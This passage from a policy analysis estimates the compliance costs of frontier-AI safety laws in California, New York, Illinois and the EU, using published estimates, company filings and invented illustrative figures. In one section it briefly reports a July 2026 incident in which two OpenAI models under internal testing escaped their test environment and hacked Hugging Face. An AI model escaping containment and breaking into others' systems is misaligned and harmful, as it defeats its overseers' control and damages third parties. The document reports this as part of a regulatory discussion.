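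OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy," the ability to operate independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

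Critics rejected both parts of the defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure the new one fell short. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

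The objection about timing has some merit. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report it released with the model, so the public learned of it only when the company was already relying on it. OpenAI kept its promise if the framework had always meant this, but if the explanation changed the meaning, the company was changing a rule while applying it.

A spokesperson for the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office could therefore open and close an inquiry without the public knowing, so its silence is weak evidence that OpenAI complied.

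The framework that OpenAI published in May would make a similar complaint harder to bring. Under it, OpenAI "tailors" safeguards to a model's capability and deployment rather than attaching a fixed list to each cyber tier. OpenAI also says that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable. Nothing shows that the February dispute led to this wording, but any company that watched it had a reason to make its commitments more flexible.

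### The July incident and OpenAI's request

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The law's definitions help explain why. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophe occurs, they cover an incident only when a model dangerously deceives its own developer, and breaking into another company's systems does not necessarily involve such deception. Lawmakers had narrowed the definition after the Business Software Alliance warned that it would lead to too many trivial reports, and the narrower version excluded an event that few people would consider minor.

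OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, so a duty to report it would probably have added little to its costs. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Responding to such demands takes lawyers' time, but that expense is not a cost of complying with SB 53.

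On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, with developers monitoring them for potential serious incidents. These would include conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, a definition that appears to fit the July incident. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

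The request suggests that OpenAI did not find SB 53 unbearably expensive, since a company struggling to comply with a law would be unlikely to ask for more requirements. But it is poor evidence of what the law costs other developers. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules after the incident, so it may have been asking the state to require work it was going to do anyway. It could also afford new monitoring duties more easily than a smaller competitor, and it had a damaged reputation to repair.

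Wiener instead argued that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. In November the state recommended stricter rules, including expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Questions that implementation has left open

Some of the law's requirements remained unsettled late in its first year. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law (Ziosi et al., 2026). The guide listed choices California still had to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

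Each choice could change what companies spend. OpenAI's framework is about twenty pages long, and if the state expected far more detail, the company would have to expand it and then follow what it added. A firm near the thresholds may need legal advice just to learn whether it is a large frontier developer. Since finishing their work on the guide, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project, has moved to OpenAI.

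John Bailey endorsed the law's basic design in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The institute generally favors free markets, so its support carries more weight than praise from the law's sponsors would. However, Bailey was arguing for transparency over detailed rules, and transparency requirements can still be expensive to meet.

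Commentators also disagree about how demanding the law is. According to a Brookings analysis, SB 53 turns abstract debates about safety into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate." Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The statute supports the group's reading, since California cannot penalize a company for honestly adopting a weak framework.

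Americans for Responsible Innovation also accuses all three leading developers of weakening or sidestepping safety promises they made over the past two years. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken a commitment that becomes too expensive if it changes its framework openly and explains why.

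## What was compliance expected to cost, and what have companies reported spending?

Most people who predicted high or low compliance costs for these laws gave no figures. Among those who did, The Future Society, a nonprofit, argued for strict European rules in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), while Rinehart argued against an early version of the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025).

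The Future Society, which supported regulation, gave the higher estimate, about $1.5 million for each model trained with 10^26 operations. Rinehart estimated the burden in hours, which at $200 an hour comes to roughly $200,000 to $600,000 for a company's first year. The Future Society considered its amount negligible because building such a model would cost about $2 billion. Rinehart objected to even the smaller burden because he doubted that the rules would make anyone safer.

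### The Future Society's estimate per model

In December 2023, shortly before the final negotiations on the AI Act, The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the strictest proposal then under discussion. This was Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Future Society first estimated the investment needed to build one model, including processors, other hardware, energy and a year of labor. It then estimated the cost of the extra work Article 28b would require, as a percentage of that investment. To capture only the incremental cost, it tried to leave out testing that companies already did.

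Internal evaluation was usually the largest cost. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, The Future Society assumed a company would add five full-time staff for three months. Three would be legal or operations officers paid €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers paid €424,906, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job posting. Each tenfold increase in computation would lengthen the work by a third, to a little over five months at 10^26.

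Outside evaluators would then supply ten expert-days a month at $3,000 a day, for one month in most cases and three at 10^26. They would charge another €30,000 in fixed fees, and some of the developer's staff would have to assist them. Finally, the developer would spend €360,000 on technical documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society took that figure from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated the cost of the same tasks for high-risk AI systems.

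As percentages of total investment, the results were:

| Training computation | Investment per model | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.59% | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | 0.21% | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.22% |
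| 10^26 | €1,993 million | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.07% |

From the top row to the bottom, the compliance cost rises only from about €820,000 to €1.4 million, while the investment grows 33-fold. The percentages therefore support the critics' argument about fixed costs as well as The Future Society's conclusion. As a share of investment, the cost to the developer of the smallest model would be about nineteen times the cost to the developer of the largest. Lawmakers later reduced this problem by setting the thresholds for the heaviest duties above the size of the smallest model.

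Several of The Future Society's assumptions raise its estimate. It used San Francisco salaries, which it puts at two to three times European ones, and it expected 90% of the largest models to fail their first external evaluation and need a second, at extra cost. Others lower the estimate. For example, it charged the full price of a computing cluster to a single model, although a developer can train many models on the same chips. If five models shared the hardware, the total compliance cost at 10^26 would be 0.32% of investment instead of 0.07%.

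The estimate also excludes the computing needed to run the tests, counting only salaries and fees. Testing an AI agent on long tasks can take a lot of computing. If these tests cost €2 million per model and five models still used the same hardware, the share would rise to 0.77%, eleven times the published figure.

The Future Society called Article 28b an "upper bound" on how onerous the AI Act's rules for these models could be. That may be a fair description of the text, but the cost estimate left out Article 28b's requirements on data governance and on summarizing copyrighted training material. It also left out the reporting of serious incidents, which the final act requires of the most advanced models' providers. By The Future Society's count, no private company had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations, so its lowest percentage was an extrapolation.

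### Rinehart's estimate in hours

Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, gave several leading language models the text of the RAISE Act and had them estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that.

A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year range runs from half a position to one and a third. Rinehart summarized it as one full-time employee. That estimate fits poorly with his description of the act as "a heavy set of requirements," because by his account it covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train and models built on them. His case against the act rests more on his view that it regulates the wrong thing. He thought the real danger was access to the materials for weapons, and that developers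 were already moving toward filters and monitoring outside the model.

The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but its estimates aren't tied to hours that companies have actually worked. Rinehart had tried something similar on three earlier AI bills and found that the language models often came close to official cost projections, though with higher costs in later years. That agreement doesn't show that either set of forecasts was right, and the language models may have learned from the same kinds of government documents that officials use.

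Rinehart took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law's costs would be. The range may also arise because the models' estimates cover different work. One might include the hours for safety tests that a developer would run anyway, while another includes only the time spent writing them up. That difference alone could be larger than the whole range. The Future Society puts internal evaluations for a 10^26 model at about 4,600 hours of extra staff time, well above Rinehart's highest figure for all first-year work.

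Rinehart also based his estimate on the June 2025 version of the act, which required regular outside audits, five years of detailed testing records and a judgment about whether each model was too risky to release. The amended act is much closer to SB 53 and has no audit requirement, so his hours are probably too high for it. However, an estimate in staff hours may leave out outside auditors' fees, and lawmakers later added other requirements. His numbers are at best a rough guide to the paperwork such laws require.

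### A worked example

If an hour of work costs a company $200, including overhead, Rinehart's first-year range would come to $214,000 to $562,000. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold above which the heaviest state duties apply, that is about 0.04% to 0.11% of annual revenue. In later years the cost would be $56,000 to $320,000, or about 0.01% to 0.06%.

The estimated cost depends much more on what the calculation includes than on the hourly rate. If outside lawyers did all of the work at $1,000 an hour, the first year would cost $1.07 million to $2.81 million, only 0.2% to 0.6% of revenue. The next table starts from Rinehart's highest figure and adds other costs one at a time. The evaluation cost is The Future Society's figure for one 10^26 model, converted at the exchange rate it used. The assumptions about security and delay are invented.

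| Cost included | Assumption | Added cost | Running total | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 2,810 hours at $200 | $0.56 million | $0.56 million | 0.11% |
| Evaluations | Extra internal and external tests of one model | $1.14 million | $1.70 million | 0.34% |
| Security | Eight more engineers at $500,000 each | $4 million | $5.70 million | 1.14% |
| Delay | One month, for a model expected to bring in $10 million a month in profit | $10 million | $15.70 million | 3.14% |

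The last total is 28 times the first, so two correctly calculated figures for the same company's "cost of compliance" could differ by that much. Some of the testing may also be counted twice, because the language models in Rinehart's exercise could have included part of it in their hours.

The additional rows belong in the total only if the law caused those expenses. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its approach to testing and security, but does not set a minimum amount of either. If a company hires eight engineers to protect its model from theft, their salaries are a cost of running an AI company. The salaries count as a compliance cost if the company hires the engineers because its lawyers fear that the published framework promises more security than it has. The same test applies to delay. If a company releases a model late because the model performs badly, the law did not cause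 the delay, even if the company was finishing its transparency report at the same time.

At a large company, delay can outweigh every other compliance cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of Rinehart's highest first-year cost about every four and a half minutes. A new model that raised revenue by 5% would bring in about $64 million a week, so delaying it by a week could postpone or lose more than a hundred times as much revenue as the paperwork costs.

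The Future Society left out the cost of delay, although its assumptions suggest that delays could be long. It assumed that an external evaluation of the largest models would last three months and that nine in ten models would need a second one. It counted the cost of the second evaluation, but not the cost of the lost time or of fixing whatever made the model fail. SB 53 does not require a developer to pass an outside test before releasing a model, so this potential cost applies only to the stricter European draft. Supporters who quote the 0.07% figure should still mention the omission.

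### Two figures that measure something else

Much larger numbers also appear in arguments about AI regulation. One is a 17% increase in the cost of an AI system from compliance, which comes from a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues of high-risk systems, the AI Act's category for uses such as screening job applicants. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats the figure as an upper estimate of what the AI Act could add to the cost of "an AI system," without mentioning that the study was about high-risk systems. The paper uses the figure to argue that software will have to take over compliance from people.

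The rules for high-risk systems differ from those for general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal did not yet include when the study came out. The percentage also does not carry over to much larger projects, because a percentage of this kind mostly reflects the size of the project the researchers had in mind. Applied to The Future Society's €2 billion model, 17% would be about €339 million, or 240 times what The Future Society expected compliance to cost. Nobody has described paperwork or testing under these laws that would cost that much. Marino and Lane also cite an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of AI systems, which would be 40% of the cost of a €1 million project but only 0.02% of the cost of a €2 billion one.

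The other figure is $344,000 per project, reported for PerceptIn, a small robotics firm. It is evidence that regulation can be a heavy burden on a small company. However, a robotics firm has to satisfy rules about machines that move among people, and it pays again for each new project. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code concern developers of very large models, and a firm like PerceptIn would fall far below their thresholds. The $344,000 figure happens to fall within the range that Rinehart's hours produce at $200 each, but neither figure confirms the other, because they describe different work under different laws.

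### What companies have disclosed

There is no widely cited company figure to compare with these estimates. One could have gone unnoticed, since the relevant filings run to hundreds of pages. But the filings available by December 2026 were unlikely to show how much companies had spent on compliance, partly because of their timing and partly because of how companies report spending.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, is an obvious place to look for compliance spending. The company filed it on October 26. Mowshowitz explains that full third-quarter financial statements were not ready by then, so the accounts run only to the end of June. They can include at most six months of spending under SB 53, plus any spending on preparation.

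The annual reports of the largest technology companies have the same problem. Alphabet and Meta use the calendar year, so their latest annual reports cover 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Their first reports on a year under the law will come out in early 2027. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its latest report covers the law's first six months. All three companies divide their operating expenses into broad functions such as research and development, marketing, and general administration. The salary of a researcher who tests a model for dangerous abilities would normally fall under research, and the salary of the lawyer who checks the resulting report would fall under administration. The income statement doesn't list either salary separately or show how much of it is due to California's law.

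American securities rules require companies to describe the effects of complying with government regulation only when those effects are material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, according to Mowshowitz, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. If the company had spent $10 million on SB 53 that quarter, the expense would have been about half of one percent of that profit, and it probably would not have had to disclose it. Yet $10 million is almost eighteen times Rinehart's highest estimate for a whole year. If a company doesn't mention compliance costs, investors can reasonably infer that the law has not seriously damaged its profits, but they can't infer that Rinehart's estimate was right.

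Prospectuses do contain many warnings. In Anthropic's, 93 of the 335 pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, noted that companies going public commonly disclose many risks. They have a legal reason to do so, because investors who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out. The page count therefore reflects legal caution more than the costs a company expects.

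A warning that a cost could be large is different from a report of money spent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The passage is not evidence that Anthropic has paid anything. Similarly, if a company writes that new AI laws "could" increase its costs significantly, that is not evidence of an observed burden, though the lack of a dollar amount does not prove that the burden is trivial.

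Anthropic also has conflicting incentives in its prospectus. It has to disclose risks fully, but it wants investors to see a profitable business. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, the prospectus could understate those costs. But that is only his interpretation, and it concerns safety in general rather than compliance with SB 53 in particular.

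Outside its financial filings, Anthropic has described the burden in qualitative terms. When it announced its SB 53 framework, it also said a federal law should have "lightweight" requirements that apply only to the largest developers, to avoid burdening start-ups and smaller companies whose models pose little risk. Anthropic supports these laws, but it thus accepts the critics' point that the same duties could weigh heavily on a small developer. Its position is consistent with a low compliance cost at Anthropic but does not include an estimate of that cost.

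Staffing figures could be more informative than spending figures, because readers can compare them with Rinehart's figure of one employee or The Future Society's figure of five. They would still need explanation, since a company might announce that 40 people work on "safety and compliance" when 35 of them had the same jobs in 2024. Another might report no new compliance staff because it had moved engineers from other projects, which then slowed. Job postings, such as the Anthropic researcher posting that The Future Society used, show what a role could pay but not how many people a law makes the company hire.

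### Why the incremental cost is hard to isolate

Even a company with perfect records of its direct costs would have to guess what it would have done without the law. If a developer had ten safety evaluators before SB 53 and has ten now, each costing $400,000 a year, comparing the two years gives an incremental cost of zero. But without the law, the company might have cut the team to six to compete with a faster rival. If it kept all ten because its published framework describes the tests they run, the law costs it $1.6 million a year.

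Compliance costs are especially hard to isolate for Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to its prospectus, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. An accountant who wanted to attribute the cost of a safety test to SB 53 would first have to show that the company's charter would not have led it to run the test anyway. Other developers also have reasons to test besides the law, including customers' demands and fear of lawsuits.

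Security spending, like the hours spent on a shared framework, is hard to divide among laws when one team's work satisfies several sets of rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that nearly all of them require measures such as protecting model weights from unauthorized access. A company could assign the security team's salaries entirely to the law that came first, split them evenly, or assign to each law only the spending that would end if that law were repealed. The last method comes closest to incremental cost, but it could give zero for every law, because the remaining rules would still require the same spending.

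A narrower and more practical measurement would cover only the tasks that exist solely because of SB 53, such as preparing the confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services and comparing an incident with the statute's definitions. A company could record the hours it spends on these tasks and publish the total, though SB 53 requires neither. The total would give a reliable minimum for the law's incremental cost, but it would leave out testing, security and delay, where the larger sums might be. A company has an incentive to publish a high number if it wants the law repealed and a low one if it endorsed the law, so a common list of tasks to count would matter more than the totals themselves.

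### The cost to California

Taxpayers also bear part of the cost. A fiscal analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature, written before the amendments of September 2025, put the cost to the state's Department of Justice at "likely in the low millions of dollars annually." The department, which is led by the attorney general, would handle enforcement, with money from the General Fund, which pays for most state services.

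This forecast was for an earlier version of the bill. Lawmakers later narrowed the bill, which may have reduced the department's work. But the attorney general now has complaints to consider about how companies interpret their own frameworks, and a single contested case could require months of work by lawyers and technical experts.

If the department spent $3 million a year and ten companies counted as large frontier developers, the state would spend $300,000 per company each year, about as much as Rinehart's estimate implies that a company would spend in its first year. The companies' costs could therefore be only about half of the total. California doesn't charge companies for the state's share, so it shouldn't count toward the law's burden on them.

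Other agencies also have duties. Under a later version of the bill that the California Legislature analyzed, the Office of Emergency Services had to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology had to advise lawmakers on whether to change which companies the law covers. The reporting system needs people who can understand a technical report within hours if lives are in danger. These duties could occupy a handful of specialists, who would add little to the emergency office's spending. The office's proposed budget for 2026–27 was about $3 billion, with 1,914 positions (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). Five of those positions would be about a quarter of one percent of the staff.

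SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. This part of the law could cost far more than everything above combined, but it takes effect only if the legislature funds it. It does not regulate anyone, and developers and the state would not need the cluster to comply with the law or enforce it, so any estimate of SB 53's total public cost should make clear whether it includes CalCompute.

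The public cost may also grow as the state takes on more checking. Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere write in their guide to implementing the law that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. They also want the state to prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Both tasks would require experts whom AI companies also want to hire. At the salary that The Future Society found in 2023, a team of ten would cost more than €4 million a year before overhead.

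## What do New York and Illinois add to the cost of complying with California?

Developers sell frontier models nationwide, so even if one state's law costs them little, the total could grow large as other states pass their own. Critics call this the patchwork problem. New York's law repeats most of SB 53 and adds registration, a fee and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois adds an annual independent audit, which will probably cost more than everything New York adds. Neither law had taken effect by early December 2026, so the evidence consists of legal texts, official preparations and lawyers' forecasts.

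### The patchwork argument

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for Andreessen Horowitz, complained in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI laws that year, and that some would impose significant costs on developers in other states. They repeated the firm's earlier argument that such costs fall hardest on start-ups, and cited a study that found small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law passed, compared with less than 5% for large companies.

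Perault and Ramaswamy also argued that a small developer cannot avoid these costs. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, partly because farmers could change all their farms, keep some separate for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy thought small AI developers lacked such options, because users can easily get around a developer's ban on using its model in New York, and another company may build the model into a product that it offers there.

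A developer that has written a safety framework for California can publish the same document nationwide at no extra cost, as long as other states require the same contents. Pork is therefore a poor comparison, because a farmer who adopts California's standard everywhere pays for it on every farm.

In September 2025 it was unclear whether New York and Illinois would add to the cost of complying with California. Perault and Ramaswamy's examples were the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, a California bill on discriminatory effects (AB 1018) and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. They did not discuss SB 53. Discrimination laws require different tests and documents than laws on catastrophic risk do, so a developer covered by both kinds would bear nearly the full cost of each.

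President Trump adopted the argument in an executive order in December 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state laws inconsistent with it (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A White House official told Spangler in September 2026 that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation," and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Conflict between laws and strictness are separate complaints. One strict law that every company follows would not be a patchwork, but it could cost more than fifty light laws that conflict.

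The number of state AI laws is also a poor guide to what a frontier developer has to do. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, counted almost 150 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but described only California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as a set of rules for frontier developers. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves accepted that many state laws deal with harmful uses inside the state and raise no constitutional problem.

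### What New York lets companies reuse

A large developer that complies with SB 53 already has most of the documents that New York requires, since the two states call for nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that New York's requirement for descriptions "in detail" might not change the framework. He expected companies that comply with SB 53 to be "most of the way there" in New York. His view carries some weight because lawyers who sell compliance advice have little reason to play down the work.

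The summaries on internal use may take more effort. California lets a developer set its own reasonable schedule for them, but New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires one every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule. A company that sends California two summaries a year might have to write four for New York. Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider negotiating for fewer.

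The final act covers far fewer start-ups than Perault and Ramaswamy feared. They warned that New York would regulate companies that build models from other companies' models. The amended definition covers only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the 10^26 threshold. It therefore appears to exclude a start-up that modifies someone else's model with modest resources. A young company that crosses the threshold but falls below the revenue test does not have to register or pay the fee.

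### Registration and the fee

Registration opened on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1 to complete it, EconoTimes reported. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs the registration portal.

The disclosure statement mostly requires facts that a company's lawyers should already have. Listing the owners takes the most work. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A publicly traded developer only has to name owners of 50% or more. Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public, will therefore have less to disclose once those shares trade. A private company that frequently raises money may have to update its statement whenever an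 investor passes 5%.

The fee is much harder to estimate. Large developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the department's costs of administering the act, including indirect costs. The act sets no amount and doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. EconoTimes' report on the opening of registration gives no figure either. The office announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September, so its budget may still grow a lot.

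As an illustration with invented numbers, if the office cost $2.5 million a year and ten registered companies split that equally, each would pay $250,000. That is more than the low estimate, based on Rinehart's hours, of a company's entire first-year cost under the act. If only five companies registered, each would pay $500,000. California's taxpayers fund the equivalent work, so even if the two states spent the same amount, the burden on companies would be heavier in New York.

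The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. California has no registration, so New York's list should be the first official record of which companies consider themselves large frontier developers. No developer has made a widely noticed complaint about registration or the fee. This is only weak evidence that companies don't mind, since they may not yet know how much they will have to pay.

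### The 72-hour deadline

In practice, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will probably replace California's 15-day one, because the two states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words and a company has no reason to investigate the same event twice. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, told Cybersecurity Law Report that the shorter deadline may be difficult to meet because there is usually "lots of chaos" while a company works out what went wrong.

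The report can be brief, and the company can amend it later. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Deciding whether the event qualifies is harder. The company needs someone who can make that decision over a holiday weekend, even if no reportable incident ever happens. A company that follows the EU Code should already have such a person, because the Code's shortest deadline is two days.

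### Rules still to come

The largest unknown in New York is how the office will use its power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency has no comparably broad power. Morrison Foerster reads the act as letting the office require further reports and publications, so the cost of compliance could rise without new legislation. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls some of the act's provisions "a marked departure" from California's law, though key definitions match.

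Lawyers expect the department to use its powers. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine called it one of the country's "most ambitious and aggressive" technology regulators. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn expected it to behave more like a banking supervisor and to enforce the filing and fee requirements vigorously. Both spoke in early 2026, before the office had any full-time staff, and based their forecasts on the department's record in other fields.

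Neither Spangler's report in September nor EconoTimes' in November mentions any rules beyond those in the act. Governor Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch." Unlike another reporting requirement, a shutdown requirement would make companies build a mechanism and keep it working. It might also need new legislation if the office's power covers only reporting and publication.

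Companies will also deal with a second authority. The attorney general's new unit will enforce the state's AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit was still hiring in mid-November.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne says no other American jurisdiction requires this. Large frontier developers must have the audits annually starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

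Unlike most of New York's requirements, an audit creates a lot of work that a company can't avoid by reusing a document. Someone has to collect evidence that the company did what its framework describes, and engineers have to answer the auditor's questions. The company also has to show outsiders confidential material without letting it leak. Fixing any gap the auditor finds costs money too, although the company may have been obliged to spend it anyway.

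There is no widely cited estimate of the audit's price, and Dunne does not offer one. The price will depend mostly on how much the auditor has to check. A small team could compare a company's records with its published framework in weeks. If the auditor also had to repeat tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the work would require rarer experts, secure facilities and a lot of computing power.

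It is also unclear who could do the audits. Accounting firms know how to run an audit but may not know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the reverse may be true of specialist evaluators. The Business Software Alliance objected in 2025 that AI auditing had few established procedures, and Illinois has in effect given the industry until 2028 to develop some. If a firm that a developer already pays to test its models does not count as independent, the developer will also have to hire a second firm and explain its systems again.

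The audit may also change how companies write their frameworks. An auditor can easily check a promise to run a certain test before every release, but not a statement that the company "may" consult outside experts. Companies could respond by making their commitments even vaguer, which would make the audit cheaper and less useful. Illinois could prevent this by telling auditors to report commitments that are too vague to check.

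A rough budget shows how the new duties compare in size. All its figures are invented except the $200 an hour used above for staff and The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day for outside experts.

| Added duty | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | 40 staff hours | $8,000 |
| Checking California documents against New York's act | 150 staff hours | $30,000 |
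| Being ready to report within 72 hours | 400 staff hours | $80,000 |
| New York fee | One-tenth of a $2.5 million budget | $250,000 |
| Illinois auditor | Four experts for 40 days each | $480,000 |
| Staff time for the audit | 600 staff hours | $120,000 |
| Total | | $968,000 |

On these assumptions, the audit makes up 62% of the total and New York's fee 26%. The remaining paperwork costs $118,000. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the total is about 0.2% of revenue. An auditor who spent a year inside the company would cost much more, but the disclosure statement would still be cheap on almost any assumption.

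### Do similar laws mean similar work?

Dunne thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated. They share definitions and core duties. California's covers transparency, New York's adds an oversight office and Illinois's adds the audit. He expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with Europe's privacy law. Agarwal usually takes a similar approach with clients, starting with a baseline that meets about 90% of a company's obligations under all the laws, then adding what individual jurisdictions require.

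If companies work this way, their costs depend mainly on the strictest version of each duty. A fourth state that copied the existing laws would add little more than another set of filings, though these small costs would add up if enough states did the same. Suppose complying with California's law costs $1 million a year and each further state adds a tenth of that. Compliance would cost $1.2 million a year for three states and $5.9 million for all fifty.

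Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland fears a worse outcome, "50 states regulating in 50 different hyper-technical ways." He called the California and New York laws "perfect examples" of why federal law should override the states. But they are poor examples of states regulating differently, because New York had agreed to rewrite its act to match California's.

However, states can enforce similar wording differently. California decided that OpenAI's July hacking incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. New York's definition is almost the same, but its office does not have to accept California's interpretation. If both laws had been in force, OpenAI might have had to report the incident in New York but not in California. Mohan said in early 2026 that it was unclear how New York would treat questions like this.

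The shared terms "foreseeable" and "material" are just as open to interpretation. Borgia pointed out that they let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unrealistic, and regulators in different states could disagree about which risks are unrealistic. A company will also soon use the same framework in both states, so each state could seek its own penalty if the company broke a promise in it.

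A cautious company would probably follow the broadest interpretation any state adopted. That would limit the number of separate compliance programs, but it would also let the strictest regulator set the standard for everyone, which is the White House's second complaint. No one can tell how far interpretations will diverge until regulators start making decisions under all three laws.

States could limit the divergence by sharing information. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential safety reports. Officials could then see how other states had handled the same incident. New York's act already allows its office to pass such reports to other government bodies. Companies would save work only if states also agreed to accept each other's filings.

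### What federal proposals would replace

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Dunne says the executive order that followed led Colorado, Utah, Texas and others to roll back or narrow legislation. The order had not stopped the three frontier laws by July 2026.

The most detailed alternative in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on June 4 by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. According to Dunne, it would turn the three states' approach into a single federal framework and override other state law. Developers would disclose their risk mitigation and safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also license organizations to audit the developers.

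The draft would address the complaint about conflicting rules, since one agency would interpret them for the whole country. It would do much less to reduce the total cost, because it would still require the audit. Licensing might make auditors easier to find, but it might also raise their fees if few organizations qualified.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the White House's 2026 framework calls for overriding state laws that regulate "AI development." How much that would save companies depends on what Congress replaces them with. Congress could also add duties that neither California nor New York imposes. For example, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in the summer of 2026 would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

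## Who signed the EU Code, who refused, and what followed?

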